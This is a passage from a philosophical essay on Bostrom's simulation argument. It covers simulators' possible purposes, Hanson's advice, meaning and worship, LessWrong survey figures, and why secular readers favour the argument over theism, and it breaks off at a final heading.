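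Humanity has not yet run any simulations of conscious people, but Kipping finds that this hardly affects the probability that we are simulated. If every civilization that runs simulations runs 1,000 of them, then, in his model, about 999 of every 1,000 realities will contain no simulations. We would therefore be almost as likely to have run none if simulations exist as if they do not. He also infers that if simulations exist, we cannot be the base civilization, since that civilization must have run some. This overlooks the long period before it ran any, though correcting the error would change his result very little.

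Kipping says that if we started running such simulations, the probability that we live in base-level reality would fall almost to zero, because we would know that simulations exist and most civilizations that ran them would themselves be simulated. Thomas denies that this must raise the odds that we are simulated, following the philosopher Peter Lewis, who argued that most simulations would probably contain no simulations of their own, so finding some in our world could be evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas imagines an unsimulated world that creates 100 simulated ones, each of which creates another 100. Of these 10,101 worlds, 99 per cent contain no simulations.

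Kipping's conclusion depends on this nesting. Suppose we give a credence of one half to there being no simulations, one quarter to Thomas's arrangement, and one quarter to an unsimulated world with 100 simulated ones that run none of their own. By SSA, treating all the worlds as equally populous, our credence that we are simulated is about 0.50. If we then run some simulations ourselves, that rules out the first possibility. About 1 per cent of worlds run simulations in each of the other two arrangements, so our discovery does not favour either, and each now has a credence of about one half. In Thomas's arrangement, 100 of the 101 worlds that run simulations are simulated, while in the other, the only world that runs them is unsimulated. Our credence that we are simulated is therefore still about 0.50.

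Bostrom himself expects little nesting. Unless base-level reality allows infinite computation, he says, most simulated civilizations may never run genuine simulations of their own.

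## What a simulator's purpose would mean for us

Someone who gives the simulation hypothesis a credence of 0.2 should give about the same credence to the claim that our world was made for a purpose, since people who run a simulation presumably want something from it. Many believers in God organise their lives around such a purpose. Whether a simulator's purpose could matter to us in the same way depends on what it is, and on whether makers' wishes have any authority over the people they make.

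### What simulators might want

In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom suggests several motives for running a simulation. Historians might replay their species' past, or change one event to see what would have followed. If Napoleon conquered Europe in the simulators' world, ours might be their study of what would have happened had he lost. Artists might make worlds as people now make films and operas. The tourist industry might re-create past ages for themed holidays. Bostrom calls the possible motives "myriad" and admits that we know almost nothing about the real ones.

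Bostrom's calculation doesn't depend on why simulators run their simulations. The term f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, for whatever reason, and a thousand simulations run for tourists raise the simulated share of people as much as a thousand run for historians. So even someone who was certain of being simulated could not use the argument to work out the simulators' motive. A wider range of possible motives makes it less likely that almost every mature civilization lacks all of them, but it also makes it harder to guess which one produced our world.

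A simulator's reason for making a world may have little to do with most of the people in it. Historians simulating how Europe would have developed without Napoleon's empire might include a rice farmer in Java only because the simulated world would be inaccurate without him. Theists usually make the stronger claim that God has a purpose for each person.

### Hanson's advice

The economist Robin Hanson thinks we can guess simulators' motives well enough to act on them. In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), he reasons by analogy with the simulations people make now, and expects that perhaps the vast majority of future ones will be for stories and entertainment. He argues that a decision should take account of every world you might be in, weighted by its probability. He uses "should" to mean what best satisfies ordinary human preferences, such as living longer, avoiding pain and being well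 thought of.

If every simulation copied the whole of human history faithfully, Hanson says, the possibility that we live in one would matter only to people who want to influence the unsimulated world or impress its inhabitants. But detail takes computing power, so he expects many simulations to be limited. He imagines a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one person from the future can attend. The simulation might last a single night and include only the people in and near the building. If the visitor went for a walk, the program might delete the other guests and generate people for the street. A simulated guest who wanted to go on living should keep the visitor at the party and make sure he enjoyed it. Saving for retirement would be pointless, and there would be no poor people in Ethiopia to help.

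Nobody knows that they are at such a party, but Hanson thinks that the likely kinds of simulation favour some choices on average.

| Advice | Hanson's reason |
|---|---|
| Live more for today | Few simulations may last through all of history |
| Care less about others | People far from the centre of interest may be crude extras |
| Make the world look likely to become rich | Simulators may prefer worlds that resemble their own past |
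| Take part in pivotal events and keep them going | Simulators may drop dull people, or stop when the event ends |
| Be entertaining | Simulators may end a simulation that bores them |
| Keep famous people happy and interested in you | Simulators may be playing the famous people themselves |
| Live a praiseworthy life | Some simulators may reward and punish |

Hanson's first readers objected that all this depends on what the simulators want. *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), a message Hanson sent to an email list, quotes this objection from the programmer Hal Finney. Mark Walker pointed out that if the simulators want to study people who don't know they are simulated, we should act as if we were not simulated. Robert Bradbury suggested to Hanson that the purpose might be to find out how many ways civilizations can destroy themselves. Simulators with that aim would have reason to keep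 the simulation running until the inhabitants succeeded or failed, which would remove Hanson's reason for living for today.

Bostrom replies in the FAQ that Hanson's considerations may be sound as far as they go, but that they are "quite weak" and that others partly outweigh them. He advises people to brush their teeth, get enough sleep, and be kind to other people and animals. An example with invented figures shows why he might be right. If you think there is a 0.2 chance that you are simulated and, if you are, a 0.1 chance that people in distant countries are unconscious extras, then the chance that a donation to them helps nobody for this reason is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Its expected benefit falls by only 2 per cent, and a slight chance that simulators reward generosity could make up for that. If both figures were 0.5, the benefit would fall by a quarter. Bostrom's answer therefore depends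 on how likely it is that we live in a small simulation.

Bostrom thinks simulators might matter more when we build AI. In his draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he proposes that the beings whose preferences prevail in the cosmos as a whole, possibly including simulators, may have established norms. If so, we may have moral and selfish reasons to build superintelligent AI that respects those norms. This too requires guessing what such beings want.

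### A selfish reason to be good

Bostrom's idea that everybody has some reason to fear judgment by simulators avoids part of this difficulty, because it requires only the possibility that some simulators reward good conduct. In *Why Make a Matrix?* he adds that if treating people morally includes judging them by moral standards, simulators who fear judgment have a reason to judge their own creations that way. This makes such judgment, and the fear of it, more likely at the next level, and so on. He calls this a "virtuous circle", but a rather tenuous one.

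Any code, moral or not, would spread in this way if following it included enforcing it on one's own creations, and many cruel codes meet that condition. Morality may not meet it, since a kind simulator might prefer not to punish anyone. People who behave well only because somebody may be watching are being prudent rather than good, a criticism that believers also face about heaven and hell. The idea would be most useful to a civilization deciding how to treat the conscious people it simulates, because its own simulators, if it has any, have faced the same decision.

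### Does being made for a purpose give life meaning?

Reward and punishment would give us a reason to do what simulators want, but believers also think that God's purpose makes their lives meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* distinguishes meaning in a person's life from the meaning of human life as a whole. Some philosophers have offered accounts of the latter that do without God, though it can seem that the human race could have a meaning only if God created it for a purpose.

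A maker's purpose is not enough by itself to make a life meaningful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* refers to Douglas Adams' comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which hyper-intelligent beings build a computer to answer the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, and it answers 42. The Earth turns out to be a second computer, built to find the question. The human characters thus have a purpose of the kind simulated people might have, but that purpose does not make their lives more meaningful.

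In *The Absurd* (1971), Thomas Nagel imagines us learning that other creatures have bred human beings for food. He argues that this would not give our lives meaning, because we would not know whether those creatures' lives mattered, and because a role that is meaningful to them need not be meaningful to us. Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), asks whether a trivial part in God's plan would satisfy us, such as one equivalent to fixing "a mildly annoying leaky faucet". Providing the background for a simulator's holiday seems no better.

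The philosopher Kurt Baier objected in 1957 that it is degrading to be made for a purpose at all, as if one were a tool. Thaddeus Metz replies in *Could God's Purpose Be the Source of Life's Meaning?* (2000) that God could offer people a purpose they are free to adopt, which would respect their ability to choose. Simulators who hide from us make no such offer. And if Chalmers is right in *Précis of Reality+* that conscious simulated beings can matter morally in roughly the way human beings do, the simulators' purpose wouldn't entitle them to use us as they liked.

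A theist can answer that Nagel's breeders and Nozick's plumber are poor models of God. The breeders' purpose is bad for us, whereas a perfectly good God wants what is best for us, and a God who lacks nothing cannot be using us to get something. On this view, knowing and loving God fulfils a human being, much as health is good for a body. Nagel concedes that believers expect to share in God's glory, as chickens do not share in the glory of coq au vin. Above all, theists often hold that God is the source of all value, in which case there is no higher standard by which God's purpose could turn out to be pointless.

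God's goodness distinguishes God from most simulators we can imagine, but not all. Suppose a kind civilization made us to love one another and designed us to find fulfilment in doing so. If loving one another is worth doing, it is worth doing whether God, a simulator or nobody intended it. The meaning then seems to come from the value of the activity, not from somebody having assigned it. A theist can say that God, unlike simulators, could not be mistaken about what is worth doing. That would be a good reason to trust God's purpose, but simulators could still have chosen the same one.

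The claim that God is the source of value separates God from a simulator much more sharply. Simulators would have to discover what is valuable, as we do, because building a computer doesn't make anyone the source of value. But the claim faces a difficulty that goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. If things are good only because God wills them, then being bred for food would have been a good purpose had God willed it. If God wills them because they are good, their value does not depend on God. Many theists reply that goodness depends on God's nature, which rules out willing anything cruel. This is coherent, but nothing we observe could show that the world's maker has such a nature. *Are you praying to a videogame God?* (2023) accordingly concludes that the simulation hypothesis makes science nearly irrelevant to ultimate questions in theology, and makes ethics and the theory of value fundamental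 to any defensible idea of the divine.

Nagel would still object that we can step back from the glory of God and ask why it matters, as we can with any human goal. Nozick's account of meaning suggests a reply. We can always ask about the point of something limited by placing it in a wider context. A simulator's research project, for example, belongs to a civilization, and we can ask about the point of that civilization too. Only something unlimited, with no wider context, would end these questions. The God of theism might be unlimited in this sense, but a simulator would not be.

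Metz thinks the best reason for supposing that meaning has to come from God is that God is unlike anything in the natural world, being timeless, unchanging and without parts. But he finds it hard to see how such a being could form a purpose and act on it. The qualities that would best distinguish God from a simulator therefore make it harder to say that God made us for anything. Theists who think of God as more like a person avoid this problem, but then it is less clear why God's purpose should be the only possible source of meaning.

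### Worship

Many theists say the purpose of human life is to worship God. Chalmers thinks a simulator would not deserve worship even if she had created us and were all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and so would not be a genuine god. In a passage of *Reality+* quoted in *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God*, he says he would respect, admire and even be in awe of the God of Abraham without feeling bound to worship him. He concludes that "no possible being is worthy of worship".

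The essay, written by a Christian, objects that Chalmers reports an intuition here without arguing for it. If respect and awe should grow with a being's power, knowledge and goodness, then an infinite being might deserve them without limit, and Chalmers would have to explain how that differs from worship. This is a fair challenge to his general claim, but the narrower claim that nobody deserves worship merely for making us is easier to defend. Parents make their children, but what the children owe them depends largely on how the parents treat them. The essay bases its own case for worship more on God's perfection and Christ's sacrifice than on the act of creation, so that case is compatible with Chalmers's view that making us would not be enough.

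Schwitzgebel doesn't think a god has to deserve worship. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* he argues that if Zeus is a god, so is our simulator, even if the simulator is a foolish adolescent playing games in his parents' basement. He treats "god" as a relational word, so a being can be a god to one world and not to another. He accepts that his disagreement with Chalmers is about terminology. Calling the adolescent a god would give us no reason to care about his plans.

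### Is a simulated life worse?

Even if a simulator's purpose gives our lives no meaning, it need not take away the meaning they already have. Chalmers argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that we can live a good life in a simulation, and that such a life is not an illusion because the things in it exist as digital processes. He reasons that photons, for instance, are whatever plays the role that physics gives to photons, and in a simulation digital entities would play that role.

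He also compares a rich virtual world, about as complex as ordinary reality, with a planet that engineers have made habitable. Life on the planet would be roughly as valuable as ordinary life, and life in the virtual world would be roughly as valuable as life on the planet, so it would also be roughly as valuable as ordinary life. If a company had prepared the planet for tourists and people were born there, few of us would think their friendships and discoveries worth less because of the company's purpose.

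Nozick's best-known thought experiment, the experience machine, seems to support the opposite view. The machine could give you any experiences you liked, such as those of writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank, and Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in. In the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality+*, Chalmers agrees that experience is not all that matters. He says that someone who wants a monogamous partner and dies happy, never learning of the partner's affairs, has had a worse life than it seemed, and that his own success would be hollow if a script had guaranteed it. But he does not think the objection applies to an ordinary simulation, where people make their own choices and have real relationships with one another. He allows that the result would be different for someone who thinks a good life requires contact with real biology.

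This defence covers only simulators who make a world without dictating what its inhabitants do. If our simulators' purpose required them to control our decisions, for example to make history follow its recorded course, Chalmers would have to accept that our lives are less good than we think.

### Small worlds

Schwitzgebel mainly worries that the simulation may be small. At the extreme, it might contain only you and your immediate surroundings, and might have started five minutes ago and end in five more. It might also be a single city, where everybody who seems to return from elsewhere has false memories, or a world created on 1 April 2024 with fossils and old buildings already in place. In any of these cases, many of the people and events we care about would never have existed. However likely we think it is that we are simulated, he says, we should assign a substantial share of that probability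 to small simulations like these, perhaps 10, 50 or even 90 per cent.

He argues that our ignorance supports this view, because if we know nothing about simulators' motives or budgets, we cannot be confident that ours built a whole planet. Simplicity doesn't settle the question either, because a planet follows simpler laws than a city with a false horizon but contains far more people and things.

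Chalmers replies that the simulators would need some way to generate false memories. Suppose only New York is simulated, and he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel, who was apparently in California. To produce convincing replies, the simulators would need something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel. The same goes for everyone New Yorkers have had a serious conversation with, and for the people those people know, so the simulation would soon have to cover the whole planet. He therefore divides his credence mainly between large simulations and tiny ones, such as a simulation of one person alone in a room for a few minutes.

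Like Bostrom on one-person simulations, he thinks that if we are simulated, we are more likely to be in a large simulation, because large ones hold more people. Even if there were a million tiny simulations for every large one of a billion people, a thousand times as many people would live in the large ones. But he is tentative, and gives at least a one in ten chance that our simulation is small, if we are in one.

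Tiny simulations are a bigger problem for Chalmers than his figures suggest, because they need so little computing. If nearly all the computing goes into the brains, as Bostrom estimates, then simulating a billion people for 50 years takes as much computing as simulating 2.6 × 10¹⁵ people for ten minutes each, leaving aside the work of inventing their memories. That is 2.6 million short lives for every long one. Both options contain the same number of moments of experience, however, and these seem better to count than people when someone is asking which kind of simulation they are in now. If simulators devoted equal computing to both kinds, the odds would be even. To get lower odds of being in a tiny simulation, Chalmers has to rely on his other point, that simulators have clear scientific reasons to run large simulations and no obvious reason to want tiny ones, though Hanson's party guest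 does have a reason. Our best guess about the size of our world thus depends on the simulators' motives, which the simulation argument leaves open.

Schwitzgebel thinks that even a large and stable simulation would be worse than a world nobody made, because its maker would be responsible for its suffering. He compares a child's death by murder or neglect with the same death in an unforeseeable accident. He would rather our world rested on "a large, stable rock". Chalmers answers that this is a reason to hope there is no creator of any kind, and that we already know how much suffering there is. He says an imperfect maker might make the world morally worse, but perhaps not worse for us. We might worry more about a sudden end, but we would also have more reason to hope for an afterlife.

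## Why the argument gets a better hearing than theism

We know very little about what a maker of our world would want from us, whether that maker is God or a simulator. Yet many nonreligious people think simulators are worth discussing and God is not. The size of this difference depends on who is asked, and the best figures come from an unusual group.

### What LessWrong's readers think

LessWrong is an online forum for people interested in reasoning and artificial intelligence. Volunteers have surveyed its readers on and off since 2009. They have asked readers several times to estimate, in per cent, the probability that God exists and the probability that we live in a simulation.

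| Survey | Answers on God | Median | Mean | Answers on simulation | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,376 | 0.01 | 8.3 | 1,320 | 10 | 24.3 |
| 2023 | 474 | 1 | 10.6 | 442 | 10 | 23.4 |
| 2024 | 236 | 1 | 14.2 | 219 | 15 | 25.8 |

The figures in the middle row come from *2023 Survey Results* by Screwtape (2024), the pseudonym of the volunteer who now runs the survey. In 2014, the median credence in simulation was a thousand times the median credence in God. The ratio was ten in 2023 and fifteen in 2024.

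The means are much closer together, with a ratio of about three to one in 2014 and less than two to one in 2024. A small number of believers who put God near 100 per cent raise the mean for God, and doubters cannot offset them with estimates below zero. Opinions about simulation also vary widely. In 2014 a quarter of respondents put its probability at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 50 per cent or more.

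These people chose to answer, so they can't be assumed to represent humanity, or even unbelievers. Their number fell from 1,503 in 2014 to 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. About four in five called themselves atheists each year, and only about 4 per cent called themselves committed theists.

The wording of the question about God also matters. In 2014 the organisers defined God as a supernatural intelligent being who created the universe. An earlier questionnaire had explained that supernatural events involve minds that are not made of anything simpler. A simulator presumably has a brain or a processor in its own world, so it would not count as supernatural, and a respondent could consistently be certain of living in a simulation and give God a probability of zero. Some readers disliked this definition because they could think of nothing more godlike than creating a universe, and the dispute resumed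 after each survey.

In 2014, respondents' credence in simulation was only weakly correlated with their belief in God (0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation would have been higher if most of them had counted simulators as gods. Belief in God and belief in supernatural events, by comparison, had a correlation of 0.70. Credence in simulation was more closely correlated with the belief that someone alive today will live to be a thousand (0.24) and the belief that medicine will one day revive people frozen after death (0.17). These correlations are also weak, but they suggest that respondents associated simulators more with future technology than with religion.

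### What everybody else thinks

Outside this circle theism is far more popular. In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a poll of 1,101 adult US citizens, 61 per cent say that God definitely exists, 10 per cent that God probably does, and 8 per cent that God definitely does not. Most academic philosophers are atheists, but most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists. Believers are more likely to take up the subject, so the theist majority among specialists is weak evidence that the arguments for God persuade those who know them best.

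God has a much larger following than the simulation argument, at least in the United States. The argument has attracted attention from people who do not believe in God, but their support for it is modest. With a median estimate of 10 or 15 per cent, the typical respondent thinks we are probably not simulated.

### How the idea reached the public

Most people who have heard of the simulation hypothesis learned of it outside philosophy journals. Virk (2025), in *The simulation hypothesis as a new technoscientific religious narrative*, traces the popular version to science fiction. Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* became a German television series in 1973 and later a film. In 1977 the novelist Philip K. Dick told a conference in Metz that we live in a computer-programmed reality, and that only small alterations in it could reveal this. *The Matrix* brought the idea to a mass audience in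 1999, four years before Bostrom's paper appeared in print.

In 2016 Elon Musk told technology executives at the Code Conference that the chance we live in base-level reality is one in billions. Virk calls Musk's version the "simplified simulation argument" and points out that Musk compares one base-level reality with perhaps billions of simulated ones, whereas Bostrom compares numbers of people.

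Musk also leaves out two of Bostrom's three propositions and so, as Kipping objects, assumes that simulations exist. Anyone who thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that nobody ever runs a simulation must put the chance of living in base-level reality at 1 per cent or more, which is at least ten million times Musk's figure.

Virk makes a smaller mistake in his summary of Bostrom when he says that the probabilities of the three propositions must add up to one. The propositions can overlap, so their probabilities can add up to more than one.

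Several critics have called the popular version a religion. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, interviewed by Moul (2025) in *The Matrix Of Reality*, says its believers have a god, the programmer, who stands above the laws of nature and might work a miracle for people who behave well. She says they also need not fear death, since they are only code. Moul compares the hypothesis to sixteenth-century Calvinism, in which God settled everyone's fate before they were born, and suggests the simulation hypothesis appeals to people because it gives their misfortunes a reason.

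The charge that belief in the simulation hypothesis is religious may be fair to some enthusiasts. But Bostrom promises neither miracles nor an afterlife, and holding a claim in a religious spirit doesn't make it false. Hossenfelder's stronger objection is that nobody knows how to reproduce even the known laws of physics on a computer except approximately. That is a real difficulty for the hypothesis, whether or not anyone thinks of the programmer as a god. She also takes Bostrom to be arguing that we probably live in a simulation, which is only one of his three possibilities.

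Virk makes the same comparison with approval, and thinks the simulation hypothesis is becoming a "religion for atheists". He argues that sages and mystics have always described hidden realities in terms of the technology around them. Buddhists pictured rebirth as a wheel, the Qur'an speaks of a scroll recording a person's deeds, and Sufi writers used mirrors and veils. On this view, computers and video games are the latest such images. Virk concedes that similar images may have spread from one region to another, in which case their similarity is no evidence of a reality behind them.

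He also distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis, both named after video game terms. In one, we are like a game's background characters, whose minds are part of the program. In the other, we are like players, with a real self outside the game and a character inside it. The word for such a character, *avatar*, comes from a Sanskrit term for a god's descent into bodily form.

The version with players is much closer to religion, because a player can outlive the character and may even have chosen its life. Bostrom's argument does not support this version, because the calculation counts people whose minds run on computers, and a player's mind runs somewhere else. People who adopt this version on Bostrom's authority are relying on an argument for a different claim.

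### Is a simulator a god?

Some believers think the comparison with religion should embarrass atheists. Robert O'Callahan, a Christian programmer, does not find the simulation argument compelling, but in *Theism And The Simulation Argument* (2016) he addresses people who do. He reasons that if we live in a simulation, its maker designed, created and sustains our universe for some purpose, and so already fits the God of deism, a creator who need not intervene. Since programmers can usually alter a running program, this maker could also work miracles and reveal itself to us. O'Callahan grants that this does not show the maker is all-knowing or good, but concludes that simulation believers should take theism seriously and should not take atheism seriously at all.

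One of O'Callahan's readers objected that a being who may be one of many is not God, so the argument does not refute atheism. O'Callahan replied that atheists normally reject the Greek gods too, and that someone who believed in a god that answers prayers and arranges a pleasant afterlife could hardly claim to be an atheist, even if that god might not be the only one.

This is a good reply to anyone who is confident that we are simulated. It is much weaker against someone who merely accepts Bostrom's argument, and O'Callahan conflates the two positions when he writes that atheism is improbable if the simulation argument is valid. Someone who gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of 0.15 must give at least 0.15 to the claim that our world has a maker of some kind, which leaves up to 0.85 for the claim that it has none.

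LessWrong readers had the same dispute in 2011. A contributor asked why people who took the simulation argument seriously still called themselves atheists and considered the question of theism closed. By theism he meant the possibility that agents of some kind, rather than impersonal processes, had made our universe. Some answered that a god must differ in kind from its creatures, so believing in simulators means believing in powerful aliens. Others said that nobody worships simulators, or that the word "God" would mislead people. One reader compared the proposal to rescuing phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, by redefining it to fit modern chemistry.

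Another contributor defended the question. He argued that many objections to God, such as the complaint that a creator is an unnecessary addition to our picture of the world, apply equally to simulators. He said his opponents did not find these objections convincing against simulators because they despised religion and found simulation intriguing. A reader replied that simulators are not simply added to the picture, because they follow from other assumptions about future computers and how to reason from one's own existence. The defender pointed out that the catechism he had learned at a Catholic school also presents a definite hypothesis, with many more adherents.

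The contributor who started the quarrel later conceded that calling such a view theism would be stupid, because of what the word suggests. This settled the dispute over the word but did not answer the defender's charge. Whether contempt or good judgment explains why the simulation argument gets a better hearing than theism depends on the reasons a secular reader could give for treating them differently.

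### A conclusion that leaves a way out

Bostrom asks his readers to accept only that at least one of three propositions is true, and two of them involve no maker. An atheist could give a credence of 0.94 to civilizations almost always perishing or losing interest in simulations, 0.03 to almost everybody like us being simulated, and 0.03 to the argument containing a mistake. She would agree with Bostrom and still be nearly sure that she was not simulated.

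The simulation argument has a weaker conclusion than theism and so needs less support, which is a good reason to hear it out. But this is no reason to prefer simulators to God, because the argument does not determine how to divide credence among its three propositions.

Theists have arguments of the same form. Leibniz's question about the endlessly copied geometry book leads to the conclusion that either some things exist without explanation or something exists that could not have failed to exist. An atheist can accept this and choose the first alternative. Many do, and discuss the argument with interest. Theists meet more resistance when they try to show that the second is true and that the necessary being is God. Moving from Bostrom's argument to the claim that we are simulated is a similar step, and it also needs additional reasons.

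The public often does not notice the step from Bostrom's three propositions to the simulation hypothesis. Musk took it without comment, and Hossenfelder attributes it to Bostrom. Readers may take the hypothesis more seriously because they have heard that a rigorous argument supports it, but the argument supports only the claim that at least one of the three propositions is true.

### Premises that secular readers already accept

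Someone who thinks that brains produce minds by physical processes, and that computers will keep improving, already accepts much of what Bostrom needs. He does not ask them to trust a scripture or have a religious experience. People reasonably take more interest in an argument when they already believe its premises.

Two hypothetical readers might agree that if computers can be conscious, the chance that we are simulated is one third. A materialist who gives a probability of 0.9 to computers being able to be conscious would then put the chance that we are simulated at 0.30. A reader who believes that a mind needs an immaterial soul, and so gives conscious computers a probability of only 0.05, would put it at about 0.017. Their estimates differ because they hold different views about minds, not because either is unfair to the idea of simulators. Similarly, a person who is convinced that everything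 has an explanation will find the cosmological argument more natural than a person who thinks that some facts have no explanation.

This reason therefore justifies a difference in how audiences receive the argument, but it does not show that an audience's beliefs are correct. One of Bostrom's premises is that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Secular readers may accept this too easily because it sounds scientific and appears alongside scientific claims. It is not part of science, and Searle, Seth and Tononi reject it for reasons that have nothing to do with God.

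Theists can also begin from science, as the fine-tuning argument does with measured physical constants. A reader who considers the simulation argument because its defenders cite physics has the same reason to consider the fine-tuning argument.

Birch objected that a simulated person has less reason to trust what we know about computers, so the familiar premises also support the argument better than they support the hypothesis that we are simulated.

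### Makers with a past

In *The God Delusion* (2006), the biologist Richard Dawkins argues that a mind able to design a universe would have to be complex, and that complex things come into existence late, through a gradual process, such as natural selection, that begins with simple ones. God is supposed to have existed from the start, with no such history, so Dawkins concludes that God almost certainly does not exist. In his view, simulators could have godlike power over us but would still differ from gods in their origin, because they would have evolved.

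The best reason a secular reader can give for taking the simulation argument more seriously than theism is probably that simulators require more of something we have seen, while God requires something of a new kind. We know of one planet where natural selection has produced creatures that build computers, but of no mind that exists without a history. Hume's Philo complained that nobody had ever watched a universe being built, but people do build simulated worlds, though only crude ones without conscious inhabitants.

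The advantage applies only to the question of who made our world. Natural selection cannot explain where the simulators' own world came from, and theists usually offer God as the answer to that deeper question. Dawkins would say that God does not answer it either, since a complex mind needs explaining at least as much as a universe does.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne denies that God is complex. In *The Existence of God*, first published in 1979, he treats theism as a hypothesis and uses Bayes' rule to assess how probable the evidence makes it. He argues that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors, and that the simplest contain no arbitrary limits. Physicists prefer to suppose that a particle has no mass rather than some very small, exact mass, unless the data require one. Swinburne says that a being with unlimited power, knowledge and freedom is likewise simpler than one with a particular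 amount of each, because a particular amount raises the question of why it is not larger or smaller.

Simulators do badly by this standard because they have a specific number, computing budget and history, and each of these details needs a reason. Swinburne's conclusion, like Bostrom's, is also about probability. He claims only that the order of the world, consciousness, reports of religious experience and other evidence together make God's existence more probable than not.

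A cumulative case of this kind can be powerful. Suppose the prior odds for God are 1 to 1,000, and that each of three independent facts is ten times as probable if God exists as if not. The odds then become

1/1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1

or even odds. But evidence on the other side multiplies too. If the amount of suffering in the world is 500 times as probable without God as with God, the odds fall back to 1 to 500. Everything depends on the individual figures, as it does in estimates of the chance that we are simulated.

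Dawkins and Swinburne disagree mainly about what makes a hypothesis simple. Swinburne judges simplicity by how briefly the hypothesis can be stated without arbitrary numbers. Dawkins judges it by what the proposed being must be able to do, and thinks a mind that follows the thoughts of billions of people at once cannot be simple, however short its description. A theist can answer that human minds are complicated because they depend on a brain with many parts, and that God has no parts.

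Leuenberger uses a mathematical measure, the length of the shortest program that would produce a thing, but it does not resolve the matter. No program can list every truth of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods, so no program could reproduce the knowledge of an all-knowing God, and the measure excludes such a being. A theist will reply that the measure assumes everything is computable. It does suit simulators, whose creations run on programs.

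Many people can reasonably accept Dawkins's reason for giving simulators a higher prior, whereas Swinburne's reason for giving God a higher prior depends on a contested idea of simplicity. Two people can both reason well and still differ in their credence in a maker who evolved. But few readers who laugh at the idea of God and not at the idea of simulators have considered whether a limited being really is the simpler hypothesis.

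*Theism Isn't So Crazy*, a series of LessWrong posts by an agnostic who gives God about even odds, has since defended theism with the forum's own Bayesian reasoning and claimed that it has a high prior. One of its arguments is anthropic, meaning that it starts from our own existence as observers. Anyone who is nearly certain of being simulated because of the self-indication assumption should take an interest in such arguments. If a God who wanted as many people as possible would create a trillion times as many as would otherwise exist, the assumption multiplies the odds for that God by a trillion.

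### Openness to evidence

Secular readers often say they prefer simulators to God because people who discuss simulators change their minds, while believers in God do not. Bostrom did lower his own credence in the simulation hypothesis, and he later stopped giving a figure.

The behavior of a claim's supporters is some guide to how far to trust their testimony, but the final test of the claim is whether observations bear on it. Observations bear on Bostrom's first two propositions, but much less on the hypothesis that we are simulated, since hearing nothing from simulators is hardly evidence against it.

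Theism is more open to counterevidence than its critics tend to allow. Suffering is evidence against a perfectly good God, and theists have spent centuries trying to answer it, whereas any amount of suffering is compatible with a simulator of unspecified character. Theists face more potential counterevidence because they claim more about their maker. They lose this advantage when they answer every case of suffering by saying that God's reasons are beyond us. Simulation believers have a similar problem when they say that simulators could hide any trace of the simulation.

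The surveys are a rough check on whether the simulation hypothesis's audience responds to new arguments. Between 2014 and 2024, several physicists and philosophers argued against the hypothesis or for a lower probability, and others argued for a higher one. The mean credence among LessWrong's respondents was 24.3 per cent in 2014 and 25.8 per cent in 2024. There is no sign here that new research was changing opinion, but the evidence is weak because different people answered each time and arguments on both sides may have cancelled out.

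### No church and no commandments

People can believe in simulators without attending services, giving up pleasures or accepting a priest's authority. Theism comes with organisations that ask for obedience and money and have sometimes done great harm. It also comes with revelations that contradict one another, so most of them must be at least partly false.

Contradictions between revelations are a good reason to distrust any particular one. The harm religious institutions have done and the demands they make are reasons to be wary of those institutions, but they do not bear on whether God exists. A secular reader who dismisses the cosmological argument because of what churches have done makes the same kind of mistake as a critic who dismisses Bostrom's argument because some of its fans hope for an afterlife.

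LessWrong's 2024 survey helps to separate resistance to revealed religion from resistance to the idea of God. Respondents gave a median probability of 0.0001 per cent that one of the world's religions is roughly correct. That is ten thousand times lower than their median for God, so much of their resistance is to revealed religion. But the survey's definition of God doesn't require a church or scripture, and respondents still thought God only a fifteenth as probable as simulation. Objections to organised religion can explain little of that gap, which may instead reflect Dawkins's point about origins, or merely the associations of the word "God".

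Having no commandments cannot count in favour of a claim about purpose, because people want to know the purpose of their lives partly to learn what to do. A maker who asks nothing of anyone is easier to believe in but does not answer that question.

### Technology and novelty

Hossenfelder thinks the simulation argument owes much of its better hearing to technical vocabulary. She tells Moul that most people do not know how computers or the laws of nature work, so it is easy to conflate the two. Most physicists would accept that the universe computes its own future, but in her view, concluding from this that it runs on a computer only replaces one word with another.

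One way to test whether vocabulary explains the difference is to restate the simulation hypothesis without computers. A philosopher might say that our world exists in the mind of a greater being, who thinks of each of us in such detail that we are conscious. Many secular readers would call that theology. If they find it far less credible than the claim that we are programs on a greater being's computer, the vocabulary may be the reason.

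The restatement leaves out the mechanism, however. We have built computers, we know they can run models of the world, and we can estimate how powerful they might become, whereas nobody knows how a mind could think another mind into existence. Readers are right to value the information about a mechanism in the technical words, but those words mislead readers who think the mechanism is better understood than it is, especially when it comes to consciousness.

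The history of the idea also suggests that technology alone was not enough to win it a hearing. Moravec's version also relied on computers, but the idea drew wide attention from philosophers only after Bostrom made it rigorous. *The Matrix* had also appeared in the meantime, and its makers then commissioned philosophical essays on the subject. Both the rigour and the film probably helped, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

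The simulation argument also benefits from being new, which has little to do with whether it is true. A secular adult has usually heard the arguments for God before, often in childhood and often from people who wanted a conversion. Bostrom's argument came from an academic who was not trying to recruit anyone. Nobody has time to examine every argument, so it is sensible to be more careful with speakers who have a stake in the answer when choosing what to read. But that caution doesn't help someone who has read both arguments judge which is better.

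### Comparing like with like

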